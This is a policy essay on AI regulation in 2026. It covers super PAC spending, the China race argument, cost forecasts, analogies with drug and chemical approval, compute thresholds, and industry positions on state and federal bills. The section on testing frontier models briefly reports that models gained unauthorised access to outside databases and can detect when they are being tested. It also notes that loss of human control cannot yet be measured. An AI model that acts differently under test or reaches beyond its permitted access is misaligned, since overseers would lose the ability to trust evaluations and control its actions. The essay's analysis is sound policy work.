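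The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said later that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future then avoided most close races. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".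 *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, though it did not count the AI groups separately. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) adds that the groups won every race in which their candidate had been the clear favourite.

These results are a poor test of whether voters accept the innovation argument. Democrats won almost everywhere, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but a person can object to a data centre nearby without having a view on safety tests. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres helped the Democrats, while *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues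 that AI probably didn't decide many votes outside certain local contests. The money did not produce a friendlier Congress. Hashim expects strong AI legislation to be much more likely now, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The race with China

Earlier industries also warned about foreign competitors, but they feared losing sales, jobs and research. In the AI debate, the competitor is also a military rival. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Vice President JD Vance warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and their surveillance.

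This changes the argument in two ways. First, the harm from a slower industry now includes weaker national security, which could outweigh a great deal of prevented harm. Second, an American rule may prevent less harm than it seems to, because a Chinese company could build the same dangerous system. Supporters add that a lead may last. Frontier models need data centres costing billions of dollars, American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and switching models is expensive for customers who have built one into their business. If AI also speeds up AI research, even a small lead could grow.

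Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that the argument needs three assumptions, and that all of them are weak:

- The lead must last. On a public site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power.
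- Rules must slow companies down considerably. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often speed them up by reducing uncertainty.
- Getting there first must make a country safer. Abiri thinks that weakly guarded models soon spread to adversaries and criminals, so the country that races ahead creates new dangers for itself.

Abiri also points out that China regulates AI. Since 2023, its developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public. But the Chinese government dropped a stricter licensing plan from its draft rules, apparently because it feared falling behind. Each country's worry about the other weakens the rules in both, which is what Abiri means by mutually assured deregulation.

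More recent figures support Abiri on how long a lead lasts. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap may be wider. But a narrow gap also supports the opposing argument, because if China is three months behind, the United States could lose its lead under a rule that delays American models by six months. Abiri accepts that sacrificing safety might be rational if even a year's superiority were decisive. The disagreement is therefore largely about what a few months' lead is worth, which neither side has measured.

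His second reply is the weakest, because nearly all his evidence comes from other industries. He cites a survey in which investors wanted clearer regulation, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. He also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing the American banking law of 2010, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

Even at its most persuasive, the China argument applies to only some AI rules. A slow licensing system for frontier models could plausibly affect the race with China, but a rule about software that screens job applicants would hardly affect it. Politicians have still used the race to argue against state AI laws in general.

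### Forecasts and measured effects

In the best-known forecast for the AI Act, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, predicted in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The Commission's external study had estimated that compliance could add 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, and the center applied that figure to all AI spending. The researchers who conducted the study replied that 17 percent was a maximum for companies with no suitable procedures in place, and that the duties covered only high-risk systems. If high-risk systems made up a tenth of AI spending, compliance would add at most 1.7 percent to the total, and the five-year cost would be about €3 billion.

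Nobody can yet check either figure against experience, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties before they applied. The measured effects come from neighbouring rules or other countries:

- Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by half.
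- Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones, and blamed EU competition law. It chose the launch dates itself, so the delay shows how Apple responded to the law and not how long compliance had to take.
- The Chinese company Baidu waited roughly six months for permission to release its chatbot, according to Abiri. He adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once officials had standardised the paperwork.
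- IBM reported that adopting common standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it needed to clear outside data for use by 58 percent. This is a company's own figure, and the standards were voluntary.

The app study is the most worrying of these for supporters of regulation, because it measured lost products as well as costs. But it concerned privacy rules for apps of every kind, and many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The economists also did not weigh the loss against the value of better privacy. The Chinese case suggests that delay depends heavily on how well officials run a review. None of this evidence supports a general figure for how much AI rules reduce innovation.

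### Small developers and independent researchers

Large companies have an obvious interest in arguing that AI rules hurt innovation, but some of the best versions of the argument come from people without one. Small developers also have an interest, but the costs of compliance can threaten their survival. The Commission's external study estimated that a company without a quality management system, which the Act requires for high-risk AI, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is roughly 10 to 17 percent of annual sales for a company with sales of €2 million, and less than 0.02 percent for one with €2 billion. Small companies told the Commission during its consultations that fragmented and duplicated rules were hurting AI innovation. The Scrutiny Board's criticism of the impact assessment supports their complaint.

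Duties written for commercial suppliers could also stop the work of open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to use and modify. These developers often earn nothing from a model and cannot know how others will use it. In 2023 the non-profit research groups EleutherAI and LAION joined GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in asking EU lawmakers for proportionate rules. Lawmakers still passed the law, but they responded to the objection by exempting most free and open-source models from some of the duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

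Academics have questioned the third premise by examining the harm open models cause. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that regulators should look at marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with a search engine or other existing tools. The paper found that researchers had not established this risk for most kinds of misuse, while open models clearly helped outside scientists and smaller competitors. This is a serious argument against restricting open models on weak evidence, but the analysis needs repeating with current models, which are far better than those of 2024 at tasks such as finding software flaws.

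The opposite case also has weaknesses. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the AI Act as a foundation for innovation, and two of the four work for companies in the online classifieds group Adevinta. They count only "responsible" innovation as innovation, so they treat a product that the Act keeps off the market for violating rights as no loss by definition, and they don't measure how many products are lost. They also hope that regulatory sandboxes will speed up AI development, but Renda and colleagues found the few examples so far, such as Spain's, "not very reassuring".

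### Evidence in comments to American regulators

When a US agency plans a rule or policy, it usually invites written comments from the public, which gives companies a chance to support their warnings with evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 such consultations on AI by 10 federal agencies. The researchers collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, unreadable files and very short comments. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment and checked its output against 107 documents they had marked by hand.

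They then compared the number of sources in comments of equal length.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 |
| Trade association | 1.7 |
| Business | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited three times as many legal sources as businesses but no more research, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to their associations. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. When they did, 64 percent of the research they cited was in preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities.

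Tran and colleagues think these habits conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they suspect may be a way to delay rules. Citation counts alone cannot establish a motive. A company may describe its own costs or test results without citing anything, and that information can be more useful to a regulator than a list of articles. The researchers did not judge whether the citations were accurate or whether officials acted on them. They also did not separate comments that predicted lost innovation from the rest. Companies can also press their case through lobbying, testimony and the media, where they have no duty to cite sources.

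## How far the comparison with drugs, chemicals and crops holds for AI

People on both sides of the AI debate compare AI with medicines. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Earlier, in July, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out an "FDA for AI", saying strict rules could hold back new technology and help China catch up, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But the history of drugs, chemicals and crops is a guide only where AI resembles them in ways that matter for regulation.

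### Six conditions for drug approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the comparison with drugs and identifies six conditions that make drug approval workable. Daniel Carpenter also led the research on FDA deadlines and drug withdrawals.

| Condition | Why drugs meet it | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | The regulator approves a particular molecule | Partly met, because users can alter a model |
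| Identifiable firms | Patents and costly trials make developers visible | Met for leading developers, but not for everyone who adapts their models |
| Tests that measure known harms | Researchers know many of the likely harms and can count cases | Met for some harms, such as hacking |
| Observable testing | Companies register trials, and outside experts take part | Mostly unmet |
| Observable development | Few companies could sell an unapproved drug widely without anyone noticing | Partly met, because large training runs are hard to hide |
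| Supportive industry structure | There are few enough firms to supervise, and doctors control use | Few leading firms, but no equivalent of doctors |

Unlike a drug, which stays the same molecule after approval, an AI model can change, because customers can train it further on their own data or connect it to new tools. This also makes evidence harder to pool. Doctors can combine reports from thousands of patients who took one drug, but two companies that start with the same model may end up with quite different systems. According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, US officials were close to finishing a voluntary review scheme in July 2026, but it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model. It is much easier to name particular models than to define that category. The think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*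 that in June the government had barred non-citizens from using two named models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

The leading AI developers are easy to find. By mid-2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to let a US government centre test their models before release. Chinese developers are well known too, though American regulators have little power over them. But the many companies that adapt models often lack the expertise and inside information to test them properly.

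Carpenter and Ezell thought the lack of good tests was perhaps the most important obstacle. Researchers can define liver damage, count cases and estimate its probability. People can list some harms from AI but don't know how likely they are, and may not have imagined others. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices.

Events since 2024 have narrowed this gap for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that models have since exploited unknown flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Testers can count the flaws a model finds, but they have no comparable measure of whether it will escape human control. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer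 and colleagues, 2025) notes that models can often detect when they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than a good result in a drug trial.

Tests can miss rare failures even when a model behaves normally in them. If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of dangerous actions is below one in 1,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, that still allows for up to 1,000 dangerous actions daily. A drug trial with 3,000 patients has the same statistical limit, but a drug reaction usually harms one patient, while a single cyberattack can harm thousands of people.

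Regulators see much less of AI testing than of drug testing. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check that they do. Lawmakers in California and New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bills, while Illinois kept it. Drug regulators don't see everything either. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. But governments could observe AI testing more closely without any scientific breakthrough. They already do this kind of oversight in banking, where American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners.

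The development stage matters more for AI than for drugs. An abandoned drug poses little danger to the public, but a thief could steal an unreleased model, and its developer may already be using it to do research. Approval at the point of sale comes too late for these risks. Large training runs need big data centres, whose operators can notice them. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing system independently checks the computing power that developers report, or whether they have disclosed every relevant run. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

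It helps that few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, relies on this in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. She concedes that open models would be nearly impossible to regulate, but thinks this matters little while a handful of companies build the frontier systems. Her argument is less convincing now that the best downloadable model is only about three months behind the best closed models on sale. AI also has no equivalent of doctors, who decide which patients get a drug and report what happens.

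Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. Several of their conditions are partly results of drug regulation, which made companies register their trials. The American drug law of 1906 let officials act only after a drug was on sale, and review before sale came decades later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. A government that waits for all six conditions before regulating AI could therefore wait forever. Lighter rules could help create those conditions, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe harms might be hard to recover from if they occur while regulators are still learning.

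In late 2026, approval seems workable for a narrow class of models, those run by known companies on their own servers and tested for measurable dangers such as hacking. Regulators could instead supervise companies rather than approve products, which avoids some of the difficulty of defining a model. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

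### Old chemicals and released models

When Congress exempted 62,000 existing chemicals in 1976, it gave them an advantage over new and possibly safer ones. AI rules can favor existing systems in the same way. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before its duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. A company with an old recruitment system therefore has a reason not to improve it, and a competitor that introduces a better one has to pay compliance costs that the first company avoids.

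Grandfathering matters less for frontier models that companies run themselves. Some chemicals stay in use for decades, but customers often replace an AI model within a year or two, so an exemption for existing models soon loses most of its value. The developer can also add safeguards for every customer at once or withdraw the model, while a solvent maker has no such control over what it has already sold.

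Models with downloadable weights are a harder problem than old chemicals. Congress could have ordered companies to test the chemicals they were still selling, and it eventually gave the EPA stronger powers to order such tests. But once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall every copy, even if a later law requires it. The model may also become more dangerous after release as people remove its safeguards, train it further or give it better tools, whereas a chemical's toxicity stays the same even if scientists take decades to discover it.

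The chemical industry's history therefore supports bringing old commercial AI systems under the same rules as new ones. It also supports testing downloadable models before release, because controls imposed afterward may not work. It does not show that any particular model is too dangerous to release, which depends on what the model adds to the tools people already have.

### Crop-breeding methods and computing power

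Under European crop law, whether a plant needed authorisation depended on how it was bred. Many AI rules similarly depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. SB 53 also uses 10^26, together with a revenue threshold of $500 million.

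A rule can instead depend on what a model can do, as a product-based crop rule depends on the plant's traits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds in their own safety policies, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). One such threshold is whether a model can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

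Regulating AI models by training computation, like regulating crops by breeding method, can lead regulators to treat similar products differently. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities with much less computation. A model can also perform better if it uses more computation while working on a problem, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing thresholds counts this computation.

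Fixed thresholds also become outdated in two ways. The computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, a sixteenfold increase in two years, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If they halved it every year, a model that needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations today would need 0.75 × 10^26 next year, and would fall below California's threshold with the same abilities. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also reports a worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the threshold. French companies did this with a threshold of 50 employees.

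The comparison with crops fails because the amount of computation used to train an AI model is a better guide to its risk than the breeding method is to a crop's. More computation has been one of the main causes of improvement in AI models, whereas a herbicide-tolerant plant has much the same effect on weeds whether the breeder used radiation or gene editing. A developer can also estimate computation before training starts, but can measure a model's abilities only after training and its effects only after people use it. A rule meant to protect a model from theft during training has to apply before the final test results are available.

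Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that lawmakers use training computation, if at all, as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination. Lawmakers should also be able to replace the measure, not just raise the threshold. Even a filter based on general ability would miss some dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a specialised model could have dangerous abilities despite scoring poorly on general tests.

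A third approach is to regulate uses. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, favors applying existing laws in each industry. This suits software that screens job applicants, since the harm depends on how employers use it, much as the spread of resistant weeds depends on how farmers spray herbicide. Regulating uses offers little protection against the theft of a model or a dangerous experiment inside the company that built it.

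### The choice of historical cases

The results of regulating drugs, chemicals and crops do not all favour one side, though anyone who draws lessons from these cases can be accused of choosing them to suit a conclusion. Drug regulation reduced the number of new medicines, while the makers of vinyl chloride greatly exaggerated the cost of protecting their workers. Even one sector can support opposite arguments. Javorsky credits the FDA with America's lead in biotechnology, but she also reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Neither the lead nor the decline shows how much of an effect regulation had.

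The choice of sectors is still biased. All three involve physical products and long political fights over safety. Technologies that did well with few special rules, most obviously software, caused fewer such fights, so a history of the fights will tend to leave them out.

Supporters of light rules often cite the early internet. In the 1990s the US government left online business largely alone, and American companies came to dominate it. Bommasani and colleagues draw the opposite lesson in their report, which California's governor requested after vetoing a stricter AI bill in 2024. The internet's early designers built it for a small, trusted community, although researchers were warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained as the network grew, and the report cites an estimate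 that consumers lose 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP a year.

Both accounts could be right, because light rules may have helped online business while leaving the network insecure. But neither shows what stricter rules would have done. The insecure design also came from a government project, so a failure to regulate companies doesn't fully explain it.

Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco to argue for disclosure. Cigarette companies publicly encouraged doubt that smoking was harmful after their own research had confirmed it, and weak federal rules displaced stronger state ones. AI developers likewise know more about their products than anyone else. Their conduct is less like that of the cigarette companies, because they have published some evidence of danger themselves. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume that AI developers share the tobacco industry's motives, and some commenters on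 a draft of their report thought AI companies were more cooperative. Tobacco is good evidence for disclosure and independent checks but poor evidence about lost innovation, because the cigarette companies mainly disputed the harm.

The report also presents pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as "positive outcomes". Seat belts save an estimated 8,900 American lives a year without making cars less useful. But cases chosen because they went well cannot show how often regulation succeeds, and some commenters complained that the draft mostly left out policy failures. Seat belts are also a simple device that prevents a familiar kind of injury, and no such device exists for most AI risks.

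Other writers prefer to compare AI with nuclear power. Javorsky argues that early neglect of safety led to accidents such as Chernobyl, and that regulators then made the rules too strict. This is a reason to regulate before a disaster, though one technology cannot establish a general pattern. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes copying the way governments sort nuclear facilities into hazard levels, each with its own safeguards. Like AI, nuclear materials can be dangerous long before anyone sells a product, so in that respect they are a closer comparison than drugs. But AI has no agreed hazard scale, and the framework would give federal agencies six months to write one.

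### Lessons that carry over

The best-supported lesson is that governments should require companies to disclose evidence of danger and let outsiders check it. Chemical, tobacco and energy companies sold very different products, but all had reasons to avoid finding or publishing such evidence. AI developers have the same reasons, even if some have been more open. Some people who are wary of regulation also support mandatory disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute once published the case against slow drug approval, and its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

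Fairly good evidence supports matching duties to risk and using a cheap filter before expensive tests. The crop rules show the problem with relying too heavily on how a product is made, and the same weakness is already appearing in AI rules that use thresholds based on computing power. AI companies will probably overestimate the direct cost of rules, as the makers of vinyl chloride did, though nobody knows whether their errors will be as large.

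The case for copying drug approval is much weaker. The FDA's history shows that a regulator can demand proof before sale while an industry keeps innovating, but it does not provide the tests an AI regulator would need. Lawmakers could try requiring approval for a few dangers that can be measured, without assuming that it would work for every danger.

The size of past losses and benefits does not carry over to AI. The 1962 amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug partly because companies had to run long trials on patients, whereas AI tests may be much quicker or require entirely different work. The good safety record of GM foods is no evidence that AI models are safe. Estimates of how many AI products or how much harm a rule would prevent have to be based on evidence about AI.

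## Conditional support for AI regulation and how to judge it

AI companies have been asking governments to regulate them since 2023, nearly always with conditions. A company's conditional support deserves to be taken seriously if the company names terms that lawmakers could write into a bill, and then backs a bill that meets them. Companies have now responded to enough state and federal bills for observers to check both.

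### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models and withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety rules. This would have been premarket approval, as for drugs. In the same month he said OpenAI might leave the EU over a much lighter law. CSIS recounts that US federal officials then came to worry more about overregulation. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

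OpenAI published a detailed plan for regulating AI on 2 June 2026, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines clause by clause. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Companies would also undergo yearly audits, report serious incidents and remain liable for severe harm. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks.

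Khan's main objection is that Congress could cancel California's law years before a working federal system replaced it. Preemption can take effect at once, but nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of human control or AI's ability to improve itself.

OpenAI asked for less government control as its models became more capable. It may have changed its mind because it decided that licensing was impractical, which would be a respectable reason.

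### What happened to SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor and take precautions against disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

Google registered as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta registered "Concerns", according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a forum post compiling the companies' positions. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed the bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and deal with matters that belonged to Congress. No state bill could have met that last objection, and Congress had no comparable bill at the time. OpenAI had not given California's lawmakers any terms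 they could accept.

Anthropic did. It registered "Support If Amended" and sent a list of changes in July. Wiener accepted many of them in August.

| Subject | Earlier text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | The state could seek them before any harm occurred | Only after harm, or when a threat was imminent |
| New regulator | A Frontier Model Division | Removed |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
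| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |

The change to penalties mattered most. A company that pays only after a disaster has some reason to be careful, but not enough if the disaster would cost more than the company is worth. For example, a developer worth $50 billion that could cause $500 billion in damage would lose at most a tenth of what others would lose, so it would tend to spend too little on prevention. Anthropic replied that officials did not yet know enough to prescribe good safety practices in advance.

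Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) calls this cautious support, while the forum post calls it neutrality. Either way, Anthropic received most of what it had asked for but did not give the endorsement that its registered position implied.

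Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, although small specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it might curtail innovation. The bill covered only expensive models in order to spare small companies.

### Support for lighter state laws

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It had no shutdown requirement, compulsory audit or new liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, while the trade groups Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress opposed it, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it.

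The forum post lists OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53, but the Future of Life Institute records no public stance from the company. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This request passes the first check because lawmakers could have written it into SB 53, but it would also have excused OpenAI from most of the law.

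New York's RAISE Act went further at first. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Trade groups opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

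By July 2026 OpenAI was presenting these laws as models for the country. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, praised California, New York and Illinois for converging on safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He also warned against a "patchwork" and against states conducting highly technical reviews. Companies found these laws easier to support because they already published their own safety frameworks, so their praise is little evidence of whether they would accept a rule that changed their plans.

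All five companies had to decide in the summer of 2025 whether to sign the EU's code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and Meta refused to sign.

### The June draft in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

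Lehane called many of the draft's provisions "thoughtful and worthy of support". The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, also praised the draft. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that ITI had lobbied for preemption, limited liability and voluntary standards. The draft made audits compulsory, so ITI's praise suggests that it wanted preemption enough to accept them. A week before the draft's release, ITI's nonprofit arm, the ITI Institute, had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives from Google, Nvidia and other companies. The trip shows that the industry had access to the aides, but not that the industry changed the text.

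Safety groups objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn a floor for those laws into "a federal ceiling". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a lawyer at the institute LawAI, judges the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but argues that its preemption makes it worse than no law.

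### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) published its own plan six days after the June draft. It proposed tests for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research, with independent evaluators and some way for the government to stop dangerous models. It said Congress should preempt state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the plan's strongest measures. In 2025 the company had opposed federal attempts to block state laws outright.

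In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill differs from the framework in several places.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
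|---|---|---|
| State laws | Preempted only by a rigorous federal law | Preempted on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Evaluators | Published standards, perhaps licences and random assignment | Register and certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | Several options, including lawsuits | Only through a federal court, and only for an imminent catastrophe |
| Updating the rules | The agency could have a broad role | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models |

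Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. A court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Under the bill, state courts and legislatures also could not suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim also found some improvements over the main bill then in Congress, including better rules on security and on AI that escapes its developer's control.

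Anthropic had a reason to want a court involved, because in June the government had barred non-citizens from using two of the company's models, and a company in that position may fear that officials will use safety powers selectively. The June framework had listed lawsuits as one acceptable safeguard. But fear of selective enforcement does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the bill would preempt state laws without meeting the condition Anthropic had set. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that after the criticism, the company said its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

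### Calls to slow down, and the antitrust problem

In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. By mid-September Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were calling for more government oversight. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that OpenAI was also lobbying Congress in private.

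AI companies that want the whole industry to slow down could break American antitrust law by agreeing to do so. The law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a joint promise to train models more slowly resembles a cartel cutting production. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

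Public statements alone are weak evidence that companies have made an agreement, because each may have reached the same view independently. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law. A private pact would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. The Court held that competitors cannot justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

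The American car industry shows why a waiver should be narrow. Car makers agreed in the 1950s to share their research on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to delay those controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could likewise use safety talks to agree to postpone an expensive safeguard.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. A bill from July would allow companies to share information about security threats, with safeguards against anticompetitive conduct, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). An agreement on how fast to develop models would go well beyond sharing such information. If the government set the pace, companies would not need an agreement among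 themselves, and the terms would be public.

### Three bills in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into the shorter FRONTIER Act in July. On 19 November Trahan announced a revision that would preserve stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

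Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much like the licensing Altman proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

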